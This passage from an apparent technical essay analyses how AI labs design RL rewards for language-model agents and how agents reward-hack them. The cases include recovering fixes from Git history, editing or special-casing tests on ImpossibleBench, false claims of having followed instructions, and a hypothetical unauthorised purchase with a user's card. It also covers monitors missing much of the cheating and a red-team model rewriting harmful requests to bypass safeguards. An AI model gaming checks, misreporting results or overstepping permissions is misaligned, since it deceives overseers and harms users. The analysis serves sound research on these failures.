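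The end-to-end reward leaves the agent more room to ask the user questions, since the answers can help it complete the task. But Zhipu doesn't list the agent's messages among the inputs to the completion check $C$. If the rule only checks the booking database, the reward is the same whether the agent's final report is accurate or false. A judging model might read the messages too, though the formula doesn't require it.

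### Checks at Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Moonshot calls its collection of checkable tasks the Verifiable Rewards Gym. For mathematics and science, it gathers questions and answers from experts, open datasets and its own extraction pipelines, and tags them by topic to find areas with too few problems. The logic tasks include Sudoku, Morse code and questions that require combining several tables. For competitive programming, Moonshot collects problems and the programs that judge solutions, and adds human-written unit tests from its pre-training data. Finally, the collection includes the GitHub issues from the previous section, which unit tests also check.

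Programs can check some requirements in Moonshot's instruction-following tasks, such as length limits, but a language model has to judge subtler ones. Moonshot expects some models to claim that they have followed an instruction when they haven't, for example by ending a 140-word reply with "this summary is under 100 words". *Kimi K2* describes an additional "hack-check layer" to detect such false claims. The paper doesn't explain how the layer works or how much a false claim reduces the reward, and it describes the layer only for instruction following, not for tool use or software tasks.

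Moonshot also trained a judge model to find sentences that make a factual claim without evidence in the context, and uses it as a reward model. *Kimi K2* mentions multi-turn tool use as a reason for this training. In principle, the judge could flag "I have moved your booking" if no tool result confirms the change. This would penalise false reports of success, but some other part of the reward would still have to credit honest reports of failure.

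The Qwen team uses rules to score reasoning problems and general tasks such as following instructions and formats. It argues that well-designed rules are precise enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers intended. It acknowledges that strict rules can reject correct answers, which is one reason it has a judging model compare some answers with a reference answer. The team uses three kinds of reward for general tasks but doesn't specify which it uses to score agent rollouts.

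DeepSeek-V3 has to write the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known result. A compiler and test cases check its solutions to programming problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls this kind of reward "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For V3.2, DeepSeek combines a rule-based reward for the outcome of agent tasks with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language.

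### Four parts out of five

Suppose the traveller now asks an agent to move five bookings from Friday to Saturday: a flight, a hotel, a hire car, a restaurant table and a theatre ticket. The theatre doesn't exchange tickets. At the end, a program gives a reward of 1 if it finds all five Saturday bookings and 0 otherwise. This hypothetical reward has the same all-or-nothing form as Zhipu's end-to-end formula.

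Suppose the agent makes eight attempts. In three, it gives up immediately. In another three, it moves four bookings and reports that the theatre won't exchange the ticket. In the remaining two, it moves the four bookings and then buys a second theatre ticket at full price with the traveller's stored card, without asking. Only those two pass the check. The mean reward is 0.25, so each attempt with a purchase scores +0.75 and each of the other six scores −0.25, whether the agent gave up or did part of the task and honestly reported what it couldn't do.

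Every step receives the score of its rollout, so adding up each step's scores across the group shows roughly what training reinforces. Moving the four bookings gets 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75, and buying the ticket gets 2 × 0.75 = +1.5. The partial reports get −0.75 in total, as does giving up. Training thus encourages the agent to do the four feasible parts and then force the fifth through.

If the agent had never bought a ticket, all eight attempts would have failed and the model would have learned nothing from them. Once an attempt at an impossible task passes the check through a loophole, the task rewards only attempts that successfully use that loophole.

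At any obstacle, stopping earns a reward of 0 and carrying on earns 1 with some probability $q$, so carrying on has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is greater than 0. Wasted money or a broken rule reduces the reward only if the check covers it. A length penalty, such as the one for V3.2, reduces the expected reward for carrying on.

This incentive is useful when an obstacle is temporary, such as a theatre website that is down for a minute. An all-or-nothing reward works well when the task is possible and the check covers everything the user cares about. DeepSeek's filter for V3.2's general tasks is meant to remove impossible tasks, but a filter based on the same check as the reward also counts a loophole as a solution. If the model has a 3% chance of finding a loophole in each of 100 attempts at an impossible task, the task has a 95% chance of passing the filter (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). In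 later training on that task with groups of eight rollouts, about 22% of the groups would contain at least one rollout that used the loophole. If the other seven rollouts in a group failed, the one that used the loophole would score +0.875.

### Software agents that look up the fix

The claims that rule-based rewards resist manipulation are most convincing for a model that writes one answer and can't reach anything else. A software agent can run commands and read files in the project it has to repair. Its training task usually starts from the state of the project just before a developer fixed a bug, but the project's Git history, which records changes to the code, may still contain the later fix. The agent can then pass the tests by finding the fix and copying it.

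The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) shows that this is difficult to prevent. It describes an 80-billion-parameter coding model trained with a reward for completing the task. The Qwen team removed the well-known leaks, including links to online copies of the project and other branches of its history. As the model became more capable during RL, it learned to recover reference fixes with other Git commands, so the team added a blocker against such attempts. With the blocker in place, the average rollout grew from 50 to 130 turns during RL, even though the team penalised rollouts that exceeded the turn limit. The team interprets the longer rollouts as a new ability to work on long tasks. They clearly show at least that an agent can become more persistent under an outcome reward, but we can't tell from the average how many of the added turns were useful.

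Xiaomi studied the same leak in an experiment on Qwen3-32B. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the software images for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, still contained the later commits. Xiaomi ran RL in these images and tracked attempts to look up the fix by counting phrases such as "git log --all" in the rollouts. It found that the model tended to exploit the leak. For its own training images, Xiaomi followed the benchmark's official correction and reports no reward hacking. If it checked with the same list of phrases, it could have missed less familiar commands like those Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to use.

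Solutions can also leak through files outside the Git history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied a finished implementation from a folder of build files, and in one case took the code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the import errors. This happened both in training and on benchmarks, so such leaks can inflate published scores as well as rewards. The team removed the extra copies and the revealing Git history. It also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent couldn't change its score by editing them.

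Human developers often check a project's history or reuse existing code, so an agent that does the same hasn't clearly cheated unless its instructions forbid it. Either way, training encourages the agent to look up the fix, because doing so gets the same reward as working it out and is usually easier.

Reward hacking seems to get worse as models become more capable and tasks more varied. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, trained its Composer 2.5 model from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a successor of K2. For some training tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Cursor reports that generating tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected reward hacking, which it saw as the model improved. DeepSeek restricts what each agent can access on its machine and network. Its agents also break their environments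 during training, sometimes by deleting essential files. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, such a crash counts as a failed rollout and is reported to the training system.

### Tests that no correct solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what models do when a coding task has no honest solution, whereas the tasks in the leak experiments always had one. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, which has mostly small, self-contained problems, and used a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In one version a test expects a wrong value, and in another two tests require incompatible results. The agent is told to follow the specification, to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, and not to modify them, so any solution that passes has violated the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team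 also discarded altered tests that the original fix or an unchanged project could pass.

Passing these tasks required cheating, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating doesn't have to increase with capability.

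Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Qwen3 family, was the only open-weight model in the comparison. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, more than 79% of its successful cheats consisted mainly of editing the tests, as with the Claude models. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test. Zhong and colleagues recommend making the tests read-only, which prevents editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

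Another experiment, closer to the theatre example, tested the effect of extra attempts. By default, an agent could submit up to ten solutions and learned after each one which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, the extra attempts raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues then let the agents end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 and o3 already had instructions to stop if they found a flaw, but the new option ended the run, so no more failure messages followed. This suggests that GPT-5 could recognise many of the faulty tasks but kept going as long as the environment required another submission.

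*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models, and most of their developers haven't published their reward rules, so it can't show that all-or-nothing rewards caused the cheating. The experiments on Git history are better evidence about the cause because they follow models during RL, but their tasks are solvable. Together, the benchmark and the experiments make the mechanism in the theatre example plausible, but they don't measure how strongly it affects Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5.

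Adding a model to detect cheating would help only partly. In the same study, monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Even at 65%, about a third of the cheating rollouts would still earn the full reward.

### Credit for single steps and completed parts

A developer can change the reward for individual steps without changing the definition of success. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team penalises only the tokens of a malformed tool call and leaves the score for the rest of the rollout unchanged, so a good search keeps its credit even if a formatting mistake follows. Zhipu instead stops the rollout and gives it 0. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor supplemented the reward during Composer 2.5's training with written feedback on particular mistakes, such as an incorrect tool call. These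 methods locate errors more precisely than a single score does. However, a program can detect a malformed call without any information about the task, but it can't detect an unauthorised purchase without information about what the user has permitted.

Partial credit changes the outcome reward. If each of the traveller's five bookings is worth 0.2, moving four of them gets a reward of 0.8. The mean reward in the original group of eight attempts becomes 0.55, so the advantage is still highest for the purchases, at +0.45, but it is now +0.25 for the partial reports and −0.55 for giving up. As training makes giving up rarer, the advantage of the partial reports falls and eventually turns negative. In a group with four purchases and four partial reports, the mean is 0.9, so the advantage is −0.1 for the reports and +0.1 for the purchases.

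Partial credit also doesn't distinguish an honest report from a false one, since it pays for the bookings and not for the message. To reward honesty, the check has to accept a correct report that the ticket can't be exchanged as the right result for the fifth part, and reject a purchase without permission:

| What the agent does | All or nothing | Partial credit | Credit for a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
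| Gives up immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves four bookings and reports the fifth as blocked | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Moves four bookings and claims to have moved five | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moves four bookings and buys a second ticket without permission | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Under the last rule, the group of four reports and four purchases still has a mean of 0.9, but the reports now score 0.1 above it and the purchases 0.1 below.

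The difficulty is that an agent could learn to report hard tasks as impossible. To prevent this, developers need training tasks that they know to be impossible, mixed with solvable ones, and should give credit for a report only on the impossible ones. Altered tests like those in *ImpossibleBench* could supply them for coding. Suppose an agent believes that a task is impossible with probability $u$, and would solve it with probability $s$ if it is possible. If cheating earns nothing, reporting the task as impossible has an expected reward of $u$ and carrying on has an expected reward of $(1-u)s$. Reporting is better when

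$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

An agent that solves 60% of solvable tasks should stop when it estimates a more than 37.5% chance that the task is impossible. If it solves only 20%, that threshold drops to about 17%. Developers who want agents to persist longer can raise the threshold by lowering the reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

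## Rewards from rubrics and model judges

A program can check whether a booking has been moved or a test passes, but not whether an explanation is clear or whether a traveller would have preferred a question to a guess. For these, the laboratories use a judging model's verdict as the reward. The judge may follow a rubric, compare the answer with a reference, or give a score after being trained on people's preferences. If it tends to give higher scores to confident answers, or to answers without questions, RL makes those more common too.

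### Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Kimi K2 acts as an actor that writes several answers to a general prompt, such as a request for a story or for advice, and then as a critic that ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. The ranking provides the reward. Moonshot trains K2 to be a critic during SFT, using open-source and in-house preference data, which typically consist of pairs of answers with the better one labeled.

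The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but according to *Kimi K2*, the critic may still weigh them against its "internal priors". The written criteria therefore don't fully determine which answer wins.

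Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts the ranking into a number. One simple way would be to set each answer's reward to the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four answers, each is compared with the other three. If the critic is consistent, the best answer wins all three, and the others win two, one and none. The rewards are then 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and subtracting the mean gives scores of +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5.

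With this conversion the mean is always 0.5, whether the answers are all excellent or all poor. The model therefore learns something from every group, whereas on a coding task it learns nothing when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. This is useful for creative writing, where most answers are acceptable and some are better than others. But it also gives weight to trivial differences. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 43 ties in a comparison of two search methods on 196 easy factual questions. A critic that has to pick a winner in such cases may choose based on length or tone, and RL will then reinforce that preference.

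### Updating the critic on checkable tasks

During RL, K2 also trains on mathematics, code and other tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot continuously updates the critic using K2's latest rollouts on these tasks. It doesn't describe the update in detail, but a natural version would show the critic pairs of attempts at the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and train it to prefer the correct one. If two of eight attempts are correct, there are 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs.

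Moonshot argues that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments in objective results, so progress on checkable tasks also improves its judgment on tasks no program can check. This is plausible for skills that both kinds of task need. For example, a critic that gets better at finding a faulty step in a proof may also get better at finding a contradiction in an essay. Using the latest rollouts also helps because the model's answers change during RL, and a critic trained only on older answers might not recognise a new trick.

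The argument is weaker for judgments that depend on what a user wants. A solved mathematics problem contains no information about whether a traveller would rather pay a surcharge or get up early. Most checkable problems also have a definite answer, so training on them could strengthen the critic's tendency to favour definite answers, though nobody has published a test of this for K2.

Moonshot's account of the loop includes no measurements of the critic, such as how often it agreed with human raters before and after the updates, and no comparison with a run in which the critic stayed fixed. K2 did well on open-ended tasks, with a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. But pre-training, SFT and the rest of RL also contributed to that result, and Arena-Hard's judge is a language model that might share some of the critic's preferences.

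### What K2's rubrics reward

Moonshot prints the core and prescriptive rubrics in an appendix, so outsiders can see part of what the critic looks for:

| Rubric | Type | What the critic assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | core | Whether the answer fully addresses the request without unnecessary detail or long lists, and gives a single answer when the user expects a choice |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | core | Whether the dialogue flows naturally, with relevant observations, a suitable tone and follow-up questions used "judiciously" |
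| Objective and grounded interaction | core | Whether the answer keeps to the substance, without flattery or comments on the question itself |
| Initial praise | prescriptive | Whether the answer begins with a compliment to the user or the question, which is forbidden |
| Explicit justification | prescriptive | Whether the answer explains why it is good or how it fulfilled the request, which is also forbidden |

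Moonshot acknowledges that this system "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the critic, which rewards direct, decisive answers when users ask for a recommendation or an explanation. Moonshot says K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty, and suggests that future versions could handle calibrated uncertainty better.

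However, neither of the two prescriptive rules that Moonshot published forbids hedging. The list may omit a rule, or the critic may apply the ban on self-justification too broadly and penalize any comment in an answer about the answer itself. Moonshot could fix the first problem by deleting the rule, but fixing the second would require retraining the critic.

Suppose a critic compares eight answers to a question that has no settled answer, four of them definite and four hedged. It prefers a definite answer to a hedged one 70% of the time and is otherwise indifferent, even to whether the answers are correct. On average, a definite answer then wins (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 7, or about 61% of its comparisons, and a hedged one wins about 39%. Subtracting the mean gives them scores of +0.11 and −0.11. When only one of the eight answers is hedged, it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training would keep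 discouraging hedging until it had almost disappeared.

Moonshot has good reasons for these rules. Many disclaimers are routine and give the user no information, and a traveller who asks for a recommendation usually wants one. The ban on flattery should also make K2 less likely to use compliments to get higher scores from the critic. But the critic has to distinguish empty disclaimers from useful warnings, and the printed rubrics don't explain how.

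The rubrics are just as unclear about clarifying questions. If a traveller asks K2 to choose between two Saturday flights, the first rubric favours a single recommendation. If the traveller only asks to move to Saturday, the critic could count a question about which flight to take as constructive guidance. But it could also deduct points because the question delays the answer, or because a remark such as "your request could mean two things" comments on the query. Moonshot doesn't define "judiciously" or give any examples, so the outcome depends on the critic's judgment.

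### Reference answers, preferences and written criteria

The Qwen team's general RL for Qwen3 covers instruction following, output formats, open-ended questions, tool use and specialised work such as answering from retrieved documents. For some tasks, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response by comparing it with a reference answer. This allows for different wordings, but the score depends heavily on the reference. A clarifying question in response to the flight request will probably score badly if the reference is a completed booking, but it should score well if the reference is also a question.

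To make Qwen3 more engaging and helpful on tasks with no reference answer, the Qwen team uses a reward model trained on human preference data. The model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It can score almost anything, but its criteria are hidden in its parameters, with no written rules to inspect. If the people who labelled the data preferred confident answers, the reward model may have learned the same preference.

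In what it calls holistic RL, Zhipu trains GLM-4.5 with several sources of feedback on roughly 5,000 prompts, divided into 7 broad, 33 narrower and 139 very specific categories. Human annotators compare answers, considering instruction following, safety and factual correctness, and Zhipu trains a reward model on their choices. A language model also scores the answers against rubrics, which differ depending on whether the prompt has an objectively correct answer.

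To train instruction following, Zhipu sorted the constraints in prompts into 7 major and 151 minor types and collected difficult prompts for each type. The feedback combines programmed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model, so an answer that exploits a weakness in one can still lose points with the others. In a run that trained only instruction following, GLM-4.5's score on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and Zhipu saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly the first 1,000 steps.

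That is a sensible check, because a model that was only learning to get high scores from its judges might show a rising reward without improving on the benchmark. But Zhipu doesn't compare this run with one that used a single source of feedback, so the result doesn't show how much the combination helped. The result also covers only instruction following, where many constraints are explicit, and it is harder to judge whether an agent should have asked a question.

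DeepSeek moved from learned preferences towards written criteria. For V3, it trained a reward model from V3's own SFT version. When a question had a known answer that could be phrased in different ways, the reward model checked whether the response matched it. For tasks such as creative writing, it assessed the response without a known answer. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, which DeepSeek says helps reduce reward hacking.

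For V3, DeepSeek also used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. This followed constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. A year later, DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a generative reward model, a judge that writes out an assessment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that every general prompt had its own rubrics. These can be much more specific than K2's core rubrics, which have to fit every conversation.

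### How criteria become one score

When a judge scores each criterion separately, the developers still have to decide how to combine the scores. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen application team and several universities, write this as

$$r(x,y) = \mathcal{A}(s_1, \ldots, s_M)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $s_m$ is the judge's score for criterion $m$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule that combines the scores.

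Suppose a traveller asks an agent only to recommend a Saturday flight. The rubric has four criteria: the agent finds both flights, mentions the surcharge, keeps its answer short and leaves the existing booking alone. One attempt meets the first three but changes the booking. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the average, the reward is 0.75. If the group's mean reward is 0.5, this attempt scores +0.25, and training reinforces the unauthorised change along with the rest of the attempt. If breaking the last criterion instead sets the reward to 0, the same attempt scores −0.5, assuming the mean is still 0.5.

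A rubric can therefore contain a good rule and still reward an agent for breaking it. DeepSeek doesn't explain how V3.2's judge combines its criteria. K2's critic compares whole answers instead of adding up points, which makes it even harder to tell how much a particular violation counts against an answer.

### Filtering tool use and scoring conversations

Moonshot uses rubrics at two stages of K2's training. Each synthetic tool task has its own rubric, which a judge uses to decide which rollouts to keep as SFT examples. During RL, the critic uses the core and prescriptive rubrics to rank K2's answers to general prompts. Moonshot doesn't say that the critic ranks tool-use rollouts.

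The SFT filter can directly affect whether K2 asks questions while using tools. The filter's judge evaluates complete rollouts, including the agent's conversation with a simulated user. If the agent asks which Saturday flight the traveller wants and then books it, the question stays in the training data. But the filter favours this rollout over one in which the agent guesses correctly only if the rubric requires the agent to ask.

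The conversation critic can affect tool use only indirectly. K2 uses the same parameters to chat and to call tools, so a preference for short, decisive answers could carry over from chat to tool use. An agent might then choose a flight on its own instead of asking the user. Moonshot doesn't test whether this happens.

The boundary between scoring conversations and scoring tool use is less clear at the other laboratories:

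| Use of a judge | Stage | What the judge assesses | Possible effect on asking during tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's task rubrics | SFT | complete rollouts with simulated tools and users | direct, through the examples kept |
| Kimi K2's core and prescriptive rubrics | RL | answers to general prompts | indirect |
| GLM-4.5's judge agent | RL | whether a multi-turn tool task is complete | direct, if answers help complete the task |
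| DeepSeek-V3.2's search rubrics | RL | responses to prompts where search helps | direct, if the rubric credits a question |

For the rubric-scored part of V3.2's search training, DeepSeek chose only prompts on which the search tool makes a measurable difference. This part is meant to train practical helpfulness as well as factual reliability, because the search questions with known answers mainly test reliability. In principle, such a rubric could reward an agent for asking users what they want to know before making dozens of searches, but it could also penalise the agent for not answering.

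K2's safety training also uses rubrics. One model rewrites harmful requests to get past K2's safeguards, for example as role-play or an academic discussion. K2 responds, and a second language model uses a rubric for that task to give a pass or fail result based on whether the attack succeeded.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The main objection to using a model as its own judge is that it has the same weaknesses in both roles. If K2 has learned a false claim, it may make the claim as the actor and accept it as the critic. RL makes this worse because it moves the model towards answers that score well, including those that score well only because the judge is wrong.

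DeepSeek's tests of V3 as a judge give some idea of how much of the error is shared across repeated judgments. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers, V3 was right 87.0% of the time on average, close to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (86.7%) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7%). When DeepSeek took the majority verdict of six judgments by V3, accuracy rose to 89.6%.

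If the six judgments had been independent and each had an 87% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss. The actual gain was far smaller, so V3 must have repeated many of the same mistakes. Voting by copies of one model mostly removes random errors and leaves the biases they share. It raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.2% on reasoning, but only from 79.8% to 82.6% on difficult chat comparisons, and it made no difference on easier ones.

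These results are from 2024, and judges have improved since then. But in the more recent *ImpossibleBench* experiments, monitoring models still missed much of the cheating on complex coding tasks. Even a judge with good criteria can miss what the agent did in a complicated rollout.

K2's prescriptive rules forbid opening compliments and sentences explaining how well the answer meets the request. A compliment may raise the critic's score as well as please the user. An explanation gives the user little, but could raise the score when the critic is checking whether the request was met. Moonshot presumably wrote the rules because K2 had used these tricks or seemed likely to. Each rule blocks a known trick, just as the Qwen team blocked Git commands that revealed the answers to coding tasks, and the model may find others.

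Updating the critic on checkable tasks can correct mistakes that also show up in those tasks, such as accepting a bad calculation. It does less to correct a preference for a confident tone, because those tasks are scored on correctness regardless of tone. Combining different kinds of feedback, as Zhipu does, should help more than repeated votes by one model, provided the sources make different mistakes. But human annotators and language models may both prefer fluent, confident answers, so combining their feedback can still leave that bias in place.

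### Checking the judge's reasons and rubrics

Some newer methods check more of what the judge does. In *Skill-RM*, the judge works like an agent. It selects the criteria that apply, can consult references or run code, and must record an observation along with its assessment of each criterion. If an agent claims to have moved a booking, such a judge could be required to cite the tool result that confirms it. Chen and colleagues report that *Skill-RM* outperforms ordinary model judges, both on reward benchmarks and when used for RL. They attribute the gains to how the judge selects and combines evidence, not just to extra tools or text. But the judge still has to interpret what it finds, and no record can show whether a user would have preferred the agent to ask a question.

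*EnGRICH* (2026) trains the judge to give better reasons. A language model identifies between one and five decisive points for comparing two answers. The judge writes a critique, and a separate model checks how well it covers those points. This verifier isn't shown which answer the judge chose, and it is frozen, so it doesn't change as the judge trains. The judge then receives the diagnosis and can revise its critique and its choice. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason can lose credit, whereas it would be rewarded if training used only a simple preference label. However, the language model that identifies the points might miss the same things as the judge.

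The rubric itself can also be flawed. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) includes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro adds one plausible but harmful criterion to a good rubric, and a comparison method must pick the better version. Each benchmark contributes 200 pairs, and ties count as half correct, so guessing would score about 50%. The test is relevant to K2's rubrics because "give a single, well-defined answer" is often good advice but can do harm when a request is ambiguous.

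The method in *Rubrics on Trial* improves each prompt's rubric for up to ten rounds before training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes the rubric, writes and edits the sample answers, and compares them. Using one model for all these steps risks shared blind spots, as in K2's loop. During RL, the rubric stays fixed and GPT-4.1-mini scores answers against it. A fixed rubric is easier to inspect than a critic that keeps changing, but it can't adapt if the model being trained later finds a way to exploit it.

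### Kimi K2.5 and rewards for finishing subtasks

Moonshot still used a generative reward model for K2's successor. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this model is part of a joint RL stage that covers both text and images. K2.5 can also act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among several subagents that work at the same time. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed, so that it doesn't have to work out which of them was responsible for a success or failure. The reward is

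$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the success and quality of the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the creation of subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that they complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much the two additional rewards count.

Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$ because the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything with a single agent. But an orchestrator can game this reward without fooling a judge, by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism". $r_{\text{finish}}$ is meant to prevent it by giving credit for completed subtasks.

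The orchestrator could also raise the second reward by assigning easier subtasks, or ones that never require a question. If a subagent stops because it needs information from the user, its subtask presumably counts as unfinished, which lowers the reward. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final result counts. This limits the incentive, although behavior learned earlier may remain if it doesn't lower the final reward.

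## Combining agent training with other skills

Rewards for tool use, mathematics and conversation all change the same parameters, so training that improves one skill can damage another. Moonshot trains every domain at once, the Qwen team trains its largest models in stages, and Zhipu and DeepSeek train separate specialists and then merge them. The choice of method affects how an agent treats its user, because much of the agent training uses coding and search tasks in which no user is present to answer the agent's questions.

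| Model | How the skills come together | Where agent training takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | SFT, then one RL stage for all domains | SFT and the joint RL stage |
| GLM-4.5 | three experts, distilled into one model, then general RL | mid-training, expert training and general RL |
| Qwen3, largest models | four stages in sequence | fourth stage |
| Qwen3, six smaller models | distillation from larger Qwen3 models | mostly in the teacher |
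| DeepSeek-V3.2 | specialists, distilled into one model, then one mixed RL stage | three agent specialists and the mixed stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | specialists, merged by on-policy distillation | mid-training and specialist training |

### Kimi K2's joint stage

In its RL stage, Kimi K2 practises mathematics, coding, instruction following, writing and more in a single run. For each task $x$, the model produces $K$ rollouts $y_1, \ldots, y_K$, and training minimises

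$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The difference $r_i - \bar r$ is the group-relative score. If two of eight attempts at the flight change succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. The fraction divides the rollout's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under the older version that generated it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The fraction's logarithm starts at 0 and rises as training makes the rollout more probable. The positive constant $\tau$ determines how strongly the formula limits such changes.

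For a single rollout, the squared expression reaches zero when

$$\pi_\theta(y_i|x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)\, e^{(r_i - \bar r)/\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the target is about 4.5 times the old probability for a successful flight change and 0.61 times for a failure. With $\tau = 5$, the factors are only 1.16 and 0.95. If training overshoots a target, the expression in brackets changes sign and pushes the probability back. The model can't hit all the targets exactly because its probabilities have to add up to 1. If a quarter of all attempts succeed, the targets add up to about 1.58 for $\tau = 0.5$ and just over 1 for $\tau = 5$, so the formula is a better approximation when the steps are small.

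The formula compares each rollout only with others on the same task, so a hard coding problem and an easy writing prompt can share a batch. But domains can still have unequal influence, because the formula doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. A task with rewards of 0 and 1 affects the model more than one with rewards between 0.4 and 0.6. A domain's influence also depends on how many prompts it contributes, and Moonshot doesn't give the proportions in its description of the joint stage.

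Moonshot says a primary challenge of this stage is improving consistently across all domains. It set a token budget for each type of task and added two stabilisers. One is an auxiliary loss, called the PTX loss, which trains the model during RL to imitate high-quality examples that Moonshot selected by hand. This is meant to stop K2 from forgetting what those examples teach and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. Moonshot says the loss substantially improves generalisation but gives no figures.

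If that set includes conversations in which the assistant asks a sensible question before acting, the auxiliary loss keeps reinforcing that habit even when no RL task rewards it. Moonshot doesn't describe the examples in enough detail to tell whether it does.

The other stabiliser is to lower the sampling temperature during training. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature $T$, the model picks each option with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at a temperature of 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an agent given an ambiguous request acts immediately 90% of the time and asks a question 10% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it asks 25% of the time, and at 0.5 about 1%. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one question is 57% at a temperature of 1 and 90% at 2. RL can only reinforce behaviour that occurs,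 so a high temperature early on helps the model discover useful alternatives. Moonshot lowers it later to make the output reliable, and gives creative writing and complex reasoning as examples of tasks that benefit from this schedule.

In GLM-4.5's reasoning training, Zhipu raises the sampling temperature when the average reward levels off, because a model that has concentrated its probability on fewer choices explores too little. Zhipu tests a range of temperatures on separate problems and uses the highest one that lowers performance by no more than 1%.

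K2's joint RL stage started from a model that had already learned to imitate specialists. For K2's SFT data, Moonshot had its earlier model K1.5 and in-house models specialized in particular domains write candidate answers, which language models or people then filtered. Moonshot kept a joint RL stage for K2.5 and extended it to images.

### GLM-4.5's experts and the distillation loop

Zhipu first trains three experts, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Each begins with a small amount of SFT, called a cold start, which teaches it enough to make RL worthwhile. Zhipu then trains the base model on millions of examples drawn from the experts' answers, a process called distillation. Some of the examples contain long reasoning and others none, so the finished model can either think first or answer at once.

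The base model has already been trained on examples of agent work by this point. During mid-training, Zhipu joins related GitHub issues, pull requests and code changes into single long documents, and later adds the synthetic rollouts. DeepSeek also included agent data in V4's mid-training to strengthen its coding. A habit of the finished model may therefore have formed before the experts were trained.

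RL on agent tasks is slow, so Zhipu alternates it with distillation. It trains the cold-start model with RL until progress stalls or a set number of steps has passed. It then replaces the original cold-start examples with responses from the RL-trained model, runs SFT on these, and resumes RL with harder tasks. To illustrate the benefit, suppose the first model solves a task 1% of the time. Only 8% of groups of eight attempts then contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If the next model solves the task 20% of the time, 83% of groups contain a success.

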